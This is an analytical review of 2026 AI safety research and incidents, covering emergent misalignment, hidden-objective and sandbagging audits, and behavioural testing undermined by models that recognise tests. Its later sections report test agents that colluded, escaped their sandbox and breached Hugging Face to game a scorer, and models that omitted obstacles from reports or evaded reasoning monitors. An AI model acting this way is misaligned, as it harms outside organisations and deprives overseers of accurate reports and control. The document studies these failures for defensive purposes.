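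Nadaf tested whether the persona exists before any harmful fine-tuning. He had a 14-billion-parameter model read the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious, and recorded how its activations differed. These differences, which are directions in the model's activation space, were similar across four unrelated subjects. When he removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions had no effect. Adding the measured directions to the original model's activations, with no fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

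The first result is less convincing than the second, because removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, and a model that has learned nothing will stay well behaved anyway. Nadaf studied only one model, and in it the teaching version of the insecure code caused at least as many misaligned answers as the ordinary version, so part of the pattern that the theory is supposed to explain was missing.

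The strongest challenge comes from Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, who think researchers should stop talking about evil personas and look at the training data. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the fine-tuning data, using the model's activations before fine-tuning:

distance = 1 − (x · m) / (|x| |m|)

Here x is the activation for the test prompt and m is the average activation for the training prompts. The distance is 0 when x and m point in the same direction. After fine-tuning, the test prompts closest to the training prompts got the most harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure is based on averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at whichever layer gave the best result, so the correlation would be weaker for single prompts.

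If the model had acquired a general evil character, one might expect it to be equally evil everywhere. Li and colleagues therefore compared fine-tuned models with models that were only told to be evil or shown eight evil answers to copy. The table shows the correlation between distance and harmfulness for each.

| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Told to be evil | Shown evil answers |
|---|---|---|---|
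| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.856 | −0.079 | +0.228 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.644 | −0.280 | −0.005 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.645 | −0.663 | +0.773 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.836 | +0.693 | +0.720 |

The researchers conclude that fine-tuning does something fundamentally different from changing a model's persona. The average results support this, but the Olmo model showed the same pattern when told to be evil as it did after fine-tuning. A persona could also be stronger in some contexts than in others, perhaps in familiar ones.

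Their evidence against a single internal cause is better. In Olmo, the direction linked to misalignment after training on bad medical advice was almost unrelated to the one for insecure code. Removing the medical direction from the medical model cut its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. A repair that works on one misaligned model may therefore make another worse. Format also mattered, as the same material caused about half as much misalignment when the team presented it as code instead of conversation.

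Even some researchers who use personas to explain emergent misalignment find the explanation incomplete. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the leading version doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether that character accounts for everything the model does. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep its characters distinct. It proposes to test this by fine-tuning a model on harmful data while training it to keep answering questionnaires in character as it did before. If the assistant still became misaligned, the damage wouldn't be necessary to the effect.

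### Could anyone have predicted it?

In the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley's team says it knows of no one who predicted this kind of behaviour. The journal article itself says that the findings surprised researchers in the field. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) claims that AI safety experts failed to predict the result in a survey registered in advance, but this claim deserves little weight because the website is anonymous and the journal article mentions no survey.

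The sceptical referee thought the researchers shouldn't have been surprised by their result. Earlier research had shown that a single internal direction controls much of a model's refusal of harmful requests, so narrow training could plausibly switch off refusal everywhere. The researchers replied that a loss of refusal didn't explain what they saw, since their models gave harmful answers to harmless questions and still refused most harmful ones. The reply is convincing. The referee was also writing after the result was known, when it is much easier to see which earlier finding might have pointed to it.

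A better clue was available in 2024. Another team had proposed that language models contain a truthful persona, and had shown that training a model on some facts could make it more truthful about unrelated ones. This suggested asking whether training on bad answers would do the reverse. Just as a rough theory of goals was enough to predict self-preservation, a rough theory of what models learn from human writing would have been enough to suspect this danger and test for it with a small experiment. It would not have predicted that GPT-4o would give misaligned answers 20% of the time, or that insecure code would have this effect and the teaching version would not.

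The methods of 2026 still can't reliably make that last distinction. Li and colleagues' distance measure predicts which questions will draw harmful answers once training has made a model misaligned. But it uses only the prompts in the training data, and Betley's team paired the same kinds of request with secure and insecure code, so it can't be used to identify which of the two datasets is dangerous. Nadaf tried to forecast the effect from the first step of training. Insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly harder in that step than the teaching version did, as the theory predicts. But ordinary, harmless chat pushed it harder than either, so a developer who used this measure to screen training data would have rejected the chat before the insecure code.

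## The hidden-objective audit: what looking inside a model adds to testing it

The researchers who explained emergent misalignment already knew what was wrong with their models. A company about to release a model may not even know whether anything is wrong with it. Since 2025, researchers have recreated this situation by training a secret flaw into a model and challenging people or other AI systems to find it. These contests help show whether an auditor has to look inside a model or can learn enough by testing it.

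### Amodei's case for looking inside

Dario Amodei (2025) makes the strongest case for studying internal mechanisms in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He bases it on the fact that nobody writes the rules a language model follows, whereas programmers do write the lines a video game character speaks. He argues that developers who don't know how a model works can't meaningfully predict harmful behaviour, and therefore struggle to rule it out.

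Developers discover jailbreaks by trying prompts, and there are far too many prompts to try them all. Amodei thinks that people who could see inside a model might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has.

Amodei's argument is most persuasive for deception, because a deceptive model would behave well during testing. He compares testing for deceit with asking someone whether he is a terrorist, where the answer may be informative but isn't reliable. He adds that because models are opaque, the danger is hard to prove as well as to find. In 2025 he knew of no solid evidence that models deceived people or sought power in real use, and he sympathised both with people who found the theoretical arguments compelling and with those who found them laughable.

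Amodei hopes for something like a medical scan that would reveal a wide range of faults in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He set Anthropic the goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He also said he would bet strongly on having a reliable scan within five to ten years, but feared that extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic had so far found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, and he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts. If the medium-sized model had only a billion, Anthropic had found about 3% of them.

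Amodei overstates how much predicting dangers depends on understanding internal mechanisms, since Omohundro predicted self-preservation from little more than a description of a system that pursues goals. Amodei's argument is much stronger when applied to ruling out a danger, which is harder than predicting one. But it assumes that an auditor with access to a model's internals will find things that a good tester misses, and researchers can check that assumption by experiment.

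### Three teams out of four

Anthropic ran an early experiment of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). A "red team" trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it. Four "blue teams" that didn't know the objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective, and Amodei says that some of the teams used interpretability tools productively.

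So auditors can sometimes uncover an objective that a model has learned to hide. But a team that found the objective with one tool might otherwise have found it with another, so the result doesn't show that any team needed interpretability. Four teams are also too few to estimate how often such an audit would succeed. If they were a random sample of auditors, three successes out of four would fit a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%.

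Researchers need to repeat the audit with and without each tool to measure what it contributes. The same person can't repeat it, because after one audit they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that can start afresh each time. The agent talks to the model, searches its training data and uses interpretability tools. It found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, and often failed because it fixed on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

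Anthropic says that the interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data by meaning were key to winning. Auditors can use the search tool to see what the model was exposed to in training, without knowing anything about its internal mechanisms. Outside auditors might not have this option, because a company could give them a model's weights and still withhold its data.

In one of Anthropic's examples, the agent used interpretability to hypothesize that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to the model. Anthropic's success rates for the agent may overstate its performance, because the company used the same game to develop the agent and to evaluate it.

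### Fifty-six models with secrets

Testing tools on a single hidden objective can't show which ones work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic.

The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods. In the milder method, the model imitated answers that did not reveal the behaviour. The harsher method also penalised answers that confessed. Combining the teaching methods with the confession training gave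 four versions of each behaviour.

An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right.

| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Reads or alters internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| A version of the model steered towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |
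| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated tester | No | 30.9% |
| Answers whose opening words a helper model had chosen | No | 51.6% |
| Messages the model wrote when made to play the user | No | 53.2% |
| The model's continuations of plain text, outside any chat | No | 58.0% |

The three best tools work by taking the model out of its usual role. A model that has learned to hide a behaviour in its assistant role may still reveal it when writing the user's side of the conversation. The model that favoured Anthropic's staff wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the favouritism. None of the interpretability tools had helped it do this. The three best tools don't read the model's internals, but they require more control over its input than an ordinary chatbot customer has.

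Interpretability tools helped with some models. They raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, but made little difference on models that had learned from conversations. On models with the harsher training, the agent did 3 to 4 percentage points worse with the tools than without them. That training also made most of the behavioural tools ineffective. Among models that had learned from conversations and had the harsher training, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

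The results were poor partly because the agent often failed to use what it saw. Some models had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder, the tool OpenAI used to find the toxic persona, identified features linked to the format of competitive programming problems. These were a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty also did harm, because they often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time on these false confessions.

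A stronger agent, or an experienced person, might have used the same clues better. But a short burst of training on one behaviour tends to leave clear traces inside a model, so these models may have been easier to interpret than one whose faults developed gradually. Sheshadri and colleagues also based their main results on a single underlying model. For now, their work is good evidence against assuming that an auditor with access to internals will do better, but it doesn't show whether that access would help more capable auditors.

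Models that hide what they can do are harder still to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that their auditors did not reliably identify such models. Detectors that used the models' internals did better than purely behavioural methods, though they raised some false alarms.

### What testers can prove without an explanation

Anthropic has also tested its routine checks on models that did not try to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data. An automated tester held about 2,100 conversations with the saboteurs and two harmless models, and a researcher then had two hours to tell them apart. He identified all five correctly by reading what the models had written and done, and put the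 chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs.

The automated tester alone would have caught only one of the three. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but averaging thousands of scores hid the evidence. Suppose 20 conversations out of 2,100 score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 2. The average is then 2.08, about the same as a slightly erratic model's. The researcher instead read the conversations with the highest scores, which improved the testing without requiring any knowledge of the model's internals.

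For dangerous abilities, the case for testing is even stronger, because doing something proves that a model can do it. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's model a simulated company network to attack. A full takeover required 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI didn't need to know how Mythos Preview planned its attack to conclude that it could take over a small, poorly defended network.

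Ten attempts are too few for AISI to estimate the success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. AISI's network also had no defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-protected company.

Failure in such a test proves much less than success. Mythos Preview couldn't complete a second simulated attack, on an industrial system. Soon afterwards, AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which completed that attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the original one in 6 of 10, up from 3. The improvement on the original attack could easily be chance, but completing an attack the earlier version couldn't is better evidence of progress. AISI had also noticed that the model got further when it could process more text, and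 was still improving at the limit AISI had set. The first failure therefore didn't prove that the model was safe around industrial systems.

### No failures in 3,000 tests

The same asymmetry applies to bad behaviour. A single instance of blackmail shows that a model will blackmail someone, at least in that situation. A tester's only evidence that it won't is the tests in which it didn't, and the strength of that evidence depends on how many tests there were.

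Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and a tester tries it n times independently. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With n = 3,000, p is about 0.001. A company whose model passes 3,000 tests without a failure can therefore say with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in a thousand uses. If customers use it 10 million times, that rate still allows up to 10,000 failures.

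This may be good enough for a chatbot that occasionally gets a recipe wrong, but it clearly isn't if each failure could disable a hospital's computers. The company would need about 3 million tests without a failure to bring the bound down to ten failures in 10 million uses, and about 30 million, three times the number of uses, to bring it down to one.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Testers often choose unusually difficult or tempting situations, and a model that passes those will probably do better in ordinary ones. But testers can't include a situation nobody has thought of, such as a request containing the trigger word in the emergent misalignment experiments.

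In principle, someone who understood a model's mechanisms could do better. An engineer can calculate the load on each beam of a bridge, so she can know that it will hold a lorry without driving 3,000 of them across it. But her calculation depends on knowing what every beam does, and nobody understands a frontier model that well.

### When a model recognises a test

The rule of three fails altogether if the model behaves differently when someone is testing it. Suppose a model recognises a share w of the tests and always behaves well in those, but never mistakes real use for a test. Only the unrecognised tests then provide any information, and the bound becomes

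p ≈ 3 / ( n(1 − w) )

| Share of the 3,000 tests the model recognises | Highest plausible failure rate in real use | Failures this allows in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 20,000 |
| 90% | 1% | 100,000 |
| 99% | 10% | 1 million |
| All | No limit | No limit |

More tests of the same kind won't help much if the model recognises nearly all of them. The tester needs to know w or make the tests harder to recognise.

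Estimating w is easier when a model writes that it thinks it is in a test, as some models do. In the blackmail experiments, Claude Opus 4 behaved much better when it wrote this. Anthropic reports each model's test results in a document called a system card. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, it says that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, from the same month, Anthropic reports that this sometimes happens.

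Looking inside a model can help show whether it behaves differently when it suspects a test, which testers can't easily learn from its answers. Researchers can look for an internal pattern that is active in obvious tests and inactive in ordinary use, then suppress it and run the tests again. When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, the model behaved more deceptively. Tests of the unaltered model may therefore overstate how honest it is when it doesn't suspect a test.

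The method uses one piece of internal knowledge to correct a known weakness in behavioural testing, then relies on behavioural tests for the result, so researchers don't need to understand the whole model. But the altered model isn't the one the company will release. A pattern linked to being tested might also be linked to caution in general, and suppressing it could then create bad behaviour that customers would never see. Researchers can check for this by suppressing unrelated patterns just as strongly and comparing the results.

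Anthropic has also used internal evidence to interpret bad behaviour. Testers could see that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve what a user wanted. Anthropic says its interpretability analyses indicate that the model was aware that these actions were transgressive while taking them. If so, there is little point in trying to fix the behaviour by teaching the model that such actions are forbidden, since it already represents them that way.

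*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a 2026 forum post, argues that Anthropic states some of its conclusions more confidently than its methods justify, though it doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. According to the post, Anthropic underestimated how often an earlier model recognised tests. The post also objects that most of the evaluators were themselves Claude models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

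### Nanda's objection

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. He explains why he changed his mind in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025). He first presented the post as a reply to Amodei, but corrected this after noticing that Amodei had never explicitly made such a strong claim.

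Nanda agrees that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could pass behavioural tests, but he objects that people hold testing to a stricter standard than interpretability. The tools for separating a model's overlapping concepts make errors, so an auditor who finds no sign of deception inside a model may have missed it, just as a tester may have missed the one prompt that triggers it. Ruling out deception means proving a negative, and Nanda doubts that either approach can do this for systems much more intelligent than people.

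In the discussion of Nanda's post, one reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could get around the problem by running only that part and discarding the rest, along with any deception in it. Another reader replied that existing explanations capture perhaps 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of a model that they address. Nanda added that a simplified copy might carry over things its makers hadn't noticed, for instance in the exact strength of each feature. He accepted the first reader's idea in principle but doubted that anyone could carry it out.

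Nanda is more enthusiastic about a much simpler tool, the probe, which he described to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, as "really boring" but effective. To make one, researchers record a model's activations x during honest and dishonest answers. They then fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that

P(dishonest) = σ(w · x + b)

is high for the dishonest answers and low for the honest ones. Here σ turns a score into a probability, as it does in RLHF. The researchers don't have to know how the model produces a lie, only that lying leaves a recognisable trace. But they do need examples that they know to be lies, and a probe trained on those may not recognise a different kind of deception.

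Nanda said he would be shocked if probes could give more than 99% confidence about unfamiliar situations in new models. Even 99% would leave people with a lot to check. Suppose a model deceives its user in one conversation out of 10,000, and a probe catches 99% of deceptive conversations and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. In 10 million conversations, the probe would catch 990 deceptions and miss 10, but it would also flag 99,990 honest conversations, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real. The probe would still help people choose which conversations to read, but it wouldn't be enough to certify that the model never deceives anyone.

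Nanda also thinks behavioural methods have more room for improvement than their critics assume. Testers can edit a model's written reasoning so that it appears to have concluded it isn't being tested. They can ask many copies of the model the same question, without letting them communicate, and look for inconsistencies. They can also set traps in which a model seems to have a chance to misbehave without being caught. Some of these methods address test awareness without looking inside the model, although a model that is good enough at spotting tests may recognise these too.

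He recommends combining methods that fail for different reasons. Suppose behavioural testing misses 10% of dangerous models and internal inspection misses 20%. If the misses are independent, only 2% of dangerous models will get past both. But if every dangerous model that passes the tests also passes the inspection, 10% will still get through, so the inspection adds nothing. Even a mediocre internal method can therefore be worth having if it catches things the tests miss. In AuditBench, the interpretability tools rarely found a behaviour that every behavioural tool had missed, but those models had not learned to recognise tests, and internal methods have most to offer with models that have.

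A company that finds signs of deception inside a model may also need to persuade other people, such as executives who want to release it. One participant in the discussion doubted that evidence from the model's internals alone would be enough. Amodei had hoped interpretability would supply the definitive evidence the debate lacked. Interpretability may help researchers find that evidence, but most people will probably want to see the model do something wrong.

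### Where the 2027 goal stands

By early 2026, Anthropic had begun to use interpretability in its checks on new models. In the February system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it experimented with several interpretability methods as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour, including sparse autoencoders and activation oracles (models trained to describe another model's activations in words).

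Published methods still fell well short of reliably detecting most problems. In AuditBench, activation oracles beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours, but sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average for any type of model. Reliable detection may still be achievable, because companies may have better tools that they haven't published, and a stronger auditor might get more out of the existing ones.

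Some interpretability researchers have stopped trying to explain models completely. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, summarised Nanda's view as being that the most ambitious vision of interpretability is "probably dead". In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explained that his team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models and would work on problems where it could measure success on existing models. One of his examples was Anthropic's work on test awareness in an earlier Claude model, where adding or removing an internal pattern had worked better than more complex methods.

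## The 2026 agent breaches and training pauses: capabilities ahead of safety

The models in AuditBench hid behaviours that researchers had planted in them, so a failed audit harmed nobody. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. By the end of September, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models twice and shelved the release of another. These events are the best evidence so far for the argument that capabilities are outpacing safety.

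### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without the internet. But about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group.

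The investigators found that the agents were mostly trying to cheat. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for a way to fool the automated scorer. They soon worked out how to produce the answers, but expected the scorer to also check how they had got them, so they attacked Hugging Face, mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how answers were obtained, so days of hacking didn't improve the agents' scores.

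OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) supports this explanation. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that an earlier training run had reinforced attempts to probe its systems, making them more common. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group, while others read the board, judged the attack unethical and left.

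Researchers could have suspected much of this from existing theory. They had known about reward hacking for a decade, and Omohundro had predicted that systems would gather resources useful for almost any goal. Some of these agents did so when they collected passwords for the group. The cooperation was harder to foresee. OpenAI thinks it came from training that taught agents to work in teams. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators called the attack a major warning shot and thought it might be the last one people get.

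OpenAI could have noticed the problem sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't realise what was happening. The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July and, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), knew that an AI system was responsible but not which model. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert only on 19 July, and its staff linked it to the break-in the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company had failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

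At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into three organisations, during tests it had set up wrongly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes the incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere as similar to OpenAI's but less severe, and argues that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own.

### Safeguards that OpenAI had but did not use

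OpenAI ran these tests with fewer safeguards than its customers get because it wanted to know what the models could do. That aim was sensible, since testing a heavily restricted model can underestimate its abilities, but the company also left out protections that would probably have stopped the attack. It later measured how often models tried to compromise its infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could cut the rate more than 100-fold.

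OpenAI also had monitors, which are AI systems that read a model's written reasoning and flag dangerous plans. It used them on many of its training runs but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

So part of the gap was between what OpenAI's safety researchers already knew how to do and what the company did in its own tests, and more safety research wouldn't have closed that part. But both of OpenAI's estimates are for a known attack, and the company had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. The monitors may do less well against a new kind of attack.

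September was a fairer test of OpenAI's controls, because the company had tightened them by then. On 20 September, a model in training got limited access to the internet and contacted another company's chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that a monitor caught it. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* puts the halt in training at 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October, so OpenAI must have stopped it almost at once. In the summer, about eight weeks had passed between the first sighting and the discovery of the attack. Monitoring had therefore improved a great deal, but containment had failed again.

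OpenAI then had AI agents attack its own training environments, and the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some link to the internet. UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* reports that METR and Redwood found several more, and that OpenAI notified over 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. The hacking skill that made these models dangerous also made them useful for finding holes in the defences. The complementarity claim is true here, but OpenAI needed much of that help because the same skill had created the danger.

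OpenAI decided to train its frontier models without live internet access. The models instead use stored copies of web pages and simulated websites, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). In September, an OpenAI security engineer had complained that people who told him to just unplug the models didn't understand the work, in which thousands of researchers build and change the training environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks for a company acting alone. OpenAI went ahead two weeks after Anthropic began restricting internet access for its own newest models.

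### What stopped, and for how long

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release, citing the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety rules. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was moving resources to safety. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its account of the incident on 26 August, and the company acknowledged "significant cost and delays to frontier research".

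On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated two days later, includes two routine tests that the company had developed from the summer's failures within two months. One tests whether the model resists a trap during difficult ExploitGym problems, and the other checks for unintended communication between agents.

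OpenAI's 11-day halt in September was its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The company then held back GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what kind of work it had done, Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The earlier pauses had followed security failures, but OpenAI stopped this release because of an alignment result, which came from testing how the model behaved towards the people it worked for.

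OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months later. OpenAI told users that the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of poor reporting, so this result is worrying. But without the same measurement for GPT-6.1, an outsider can't tell whether the delay led to an improvement. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. This led the blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, to expect that such monitoring would soon have little value where it matters.

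Anthropic said in August that it had also stopped some work, halting outside cybersecurity tests and pausing its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Governments can also force a stop. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its abilities similar to those of the two Anthropic models.

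*From AGI to ASI* had suggested in passing that alignment difficulties might become a bottleneck for capabilities research. This briefly happened in 2026, because OpenAI couldn't responsibly keep training models that it couldn't contain in their test environments. But the pauses lasted days or weeks, and OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to resume, while under pressure to do so.

The events show that two leading developers tested agents before they could contain them, but not how common such failures are. METR reports that OpenAI's experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the main message board, and agents with solvable tasks had less reason to look for it. Companies that investigate their failures and publish the results also look worse than companies that don't.

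### Measuring the gap

One common measure of a model's capability is the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of about an hour and a half, and that Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks a year later. That eightfold increase is three doublings, or one about every four months.

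AI systems may be speeding up this growth by helping to build their successors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that a typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier, and that AI models now write 80% of the company's code. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first released model that OpenAI has classified as reaching the "High" level for AI self-improvement.

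But lines of code are a poor measure of research progress, since a model can produce many that nobody needed. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes Noah Giansiracusa, who thinks the figures on AI-written code show only that the technology is helpful. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, accused the big companies of jumping on a "hype train". Their criticism is fair for the code figures, but the growth in task length is separate evidence that doesn't depend on who wrote the programs.

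Figures for safety research are less complete. OpenAI says it moved staff to safety and used much more computing power for monitoring, but it doesn't say how many people or how much money this involved. The LessWrong study counts 521 publications, but nobody has measured how much danger each one removed. METR is unusually specific about its own investigation. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of computing, which the company supplied free. To read all 70,000 messages and files in that time, each person would have had to read about 3,900 a day. They also had some 1,300 very long transcripts, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

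Even complete figures on staff, papers and spending would be hard to compare with task length. They measure what goes into safety research, while task length measures what comes out of capabilities research. The best measure of what comes out of safety research would be the harm it prevents, and that depends on how people use the models:

expected harm = number of runs × chance of a harmful failure per run × damage per failure

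Suppose a new safeguard makes failures 100 times rarer, roughly the improvement OpenAI measured. If the company then runs 20 times as many agents, and each failure does 10 times as much damage because the agents are more capable, expected harm still doubles (20 × 10 / 100 = 2). If the number of agents and the damage per failure stay the same, expected harm falls by 99%. Expected harm could therefore fall sharply or rise after the same safety advance. Nobody knows how much damage per failure rises when task length doubles, so capabilities and safety progress can't be measured on the same scale.

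A narrower question is whether a company's safeguards held against the models it had at the time. OpenAI's containment failed in July and again in September.

### Work that more people can't speed up

Nate Soares has argued that some alignment research has to happen in sequence. More people can speed up the work of observing how models behave, because they can do it in parallel. But if a field first has to find the right concepts, each step depends on the one before. Soares doubts that a larger team could have helped Einstein reach general relativity sooner. He thinks a new generation sometimes has to grow up with a half-right theory before anyone can see what is wrong with it.

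A simple formula shows why this matters:

time needed = S + P/n

S is the time needed for steps that must be done in order, P is the work that researchers can divide among themselves, and n is the number of researchers. If S is 18 months and P is 900 researcher-months, 100 researchers need 18 + 9 = 27 months and 900 researchers need 18 + 1 = 19 months, and adding more researchers can't bring the total below 18 months.

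In Soares's example, alignment needs 25 years of sequential work and AGI is 26 years away. A project that brings AGI forward by two years leaves only 24, which is too few, even if the project also completes 900 researcher-years of work that can be divided among people. He uses this to answer researchers who defend a project by saying that it helps alignment more than capabilities. Even if they are right, that doesn't make up for the loss if the project uses up time that the sequential work needs.

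The table shows how far models might advance during 18 months of sequential work, starting from 12-hour tasks. It assumes a 40-hour working week.

| Task length doubles every | Growth in 18 months | Length of task at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2^(18/4) ≈ 23-fold | About 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks |
| 7 months | 2^(18/7) ≈ 6-fold | About 71 hours, or nearly two working weeks |

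At the faster rate, researchers who began by studying models that could do a day and a half of work would finish when models could do almost seven weeks' worth. Their results might still apply, but they would have to check. Hiring more people wouldn't help with this, but slowing capabilities to the slower rate would mean that the models at the end of the study could do about a quarter as much work.

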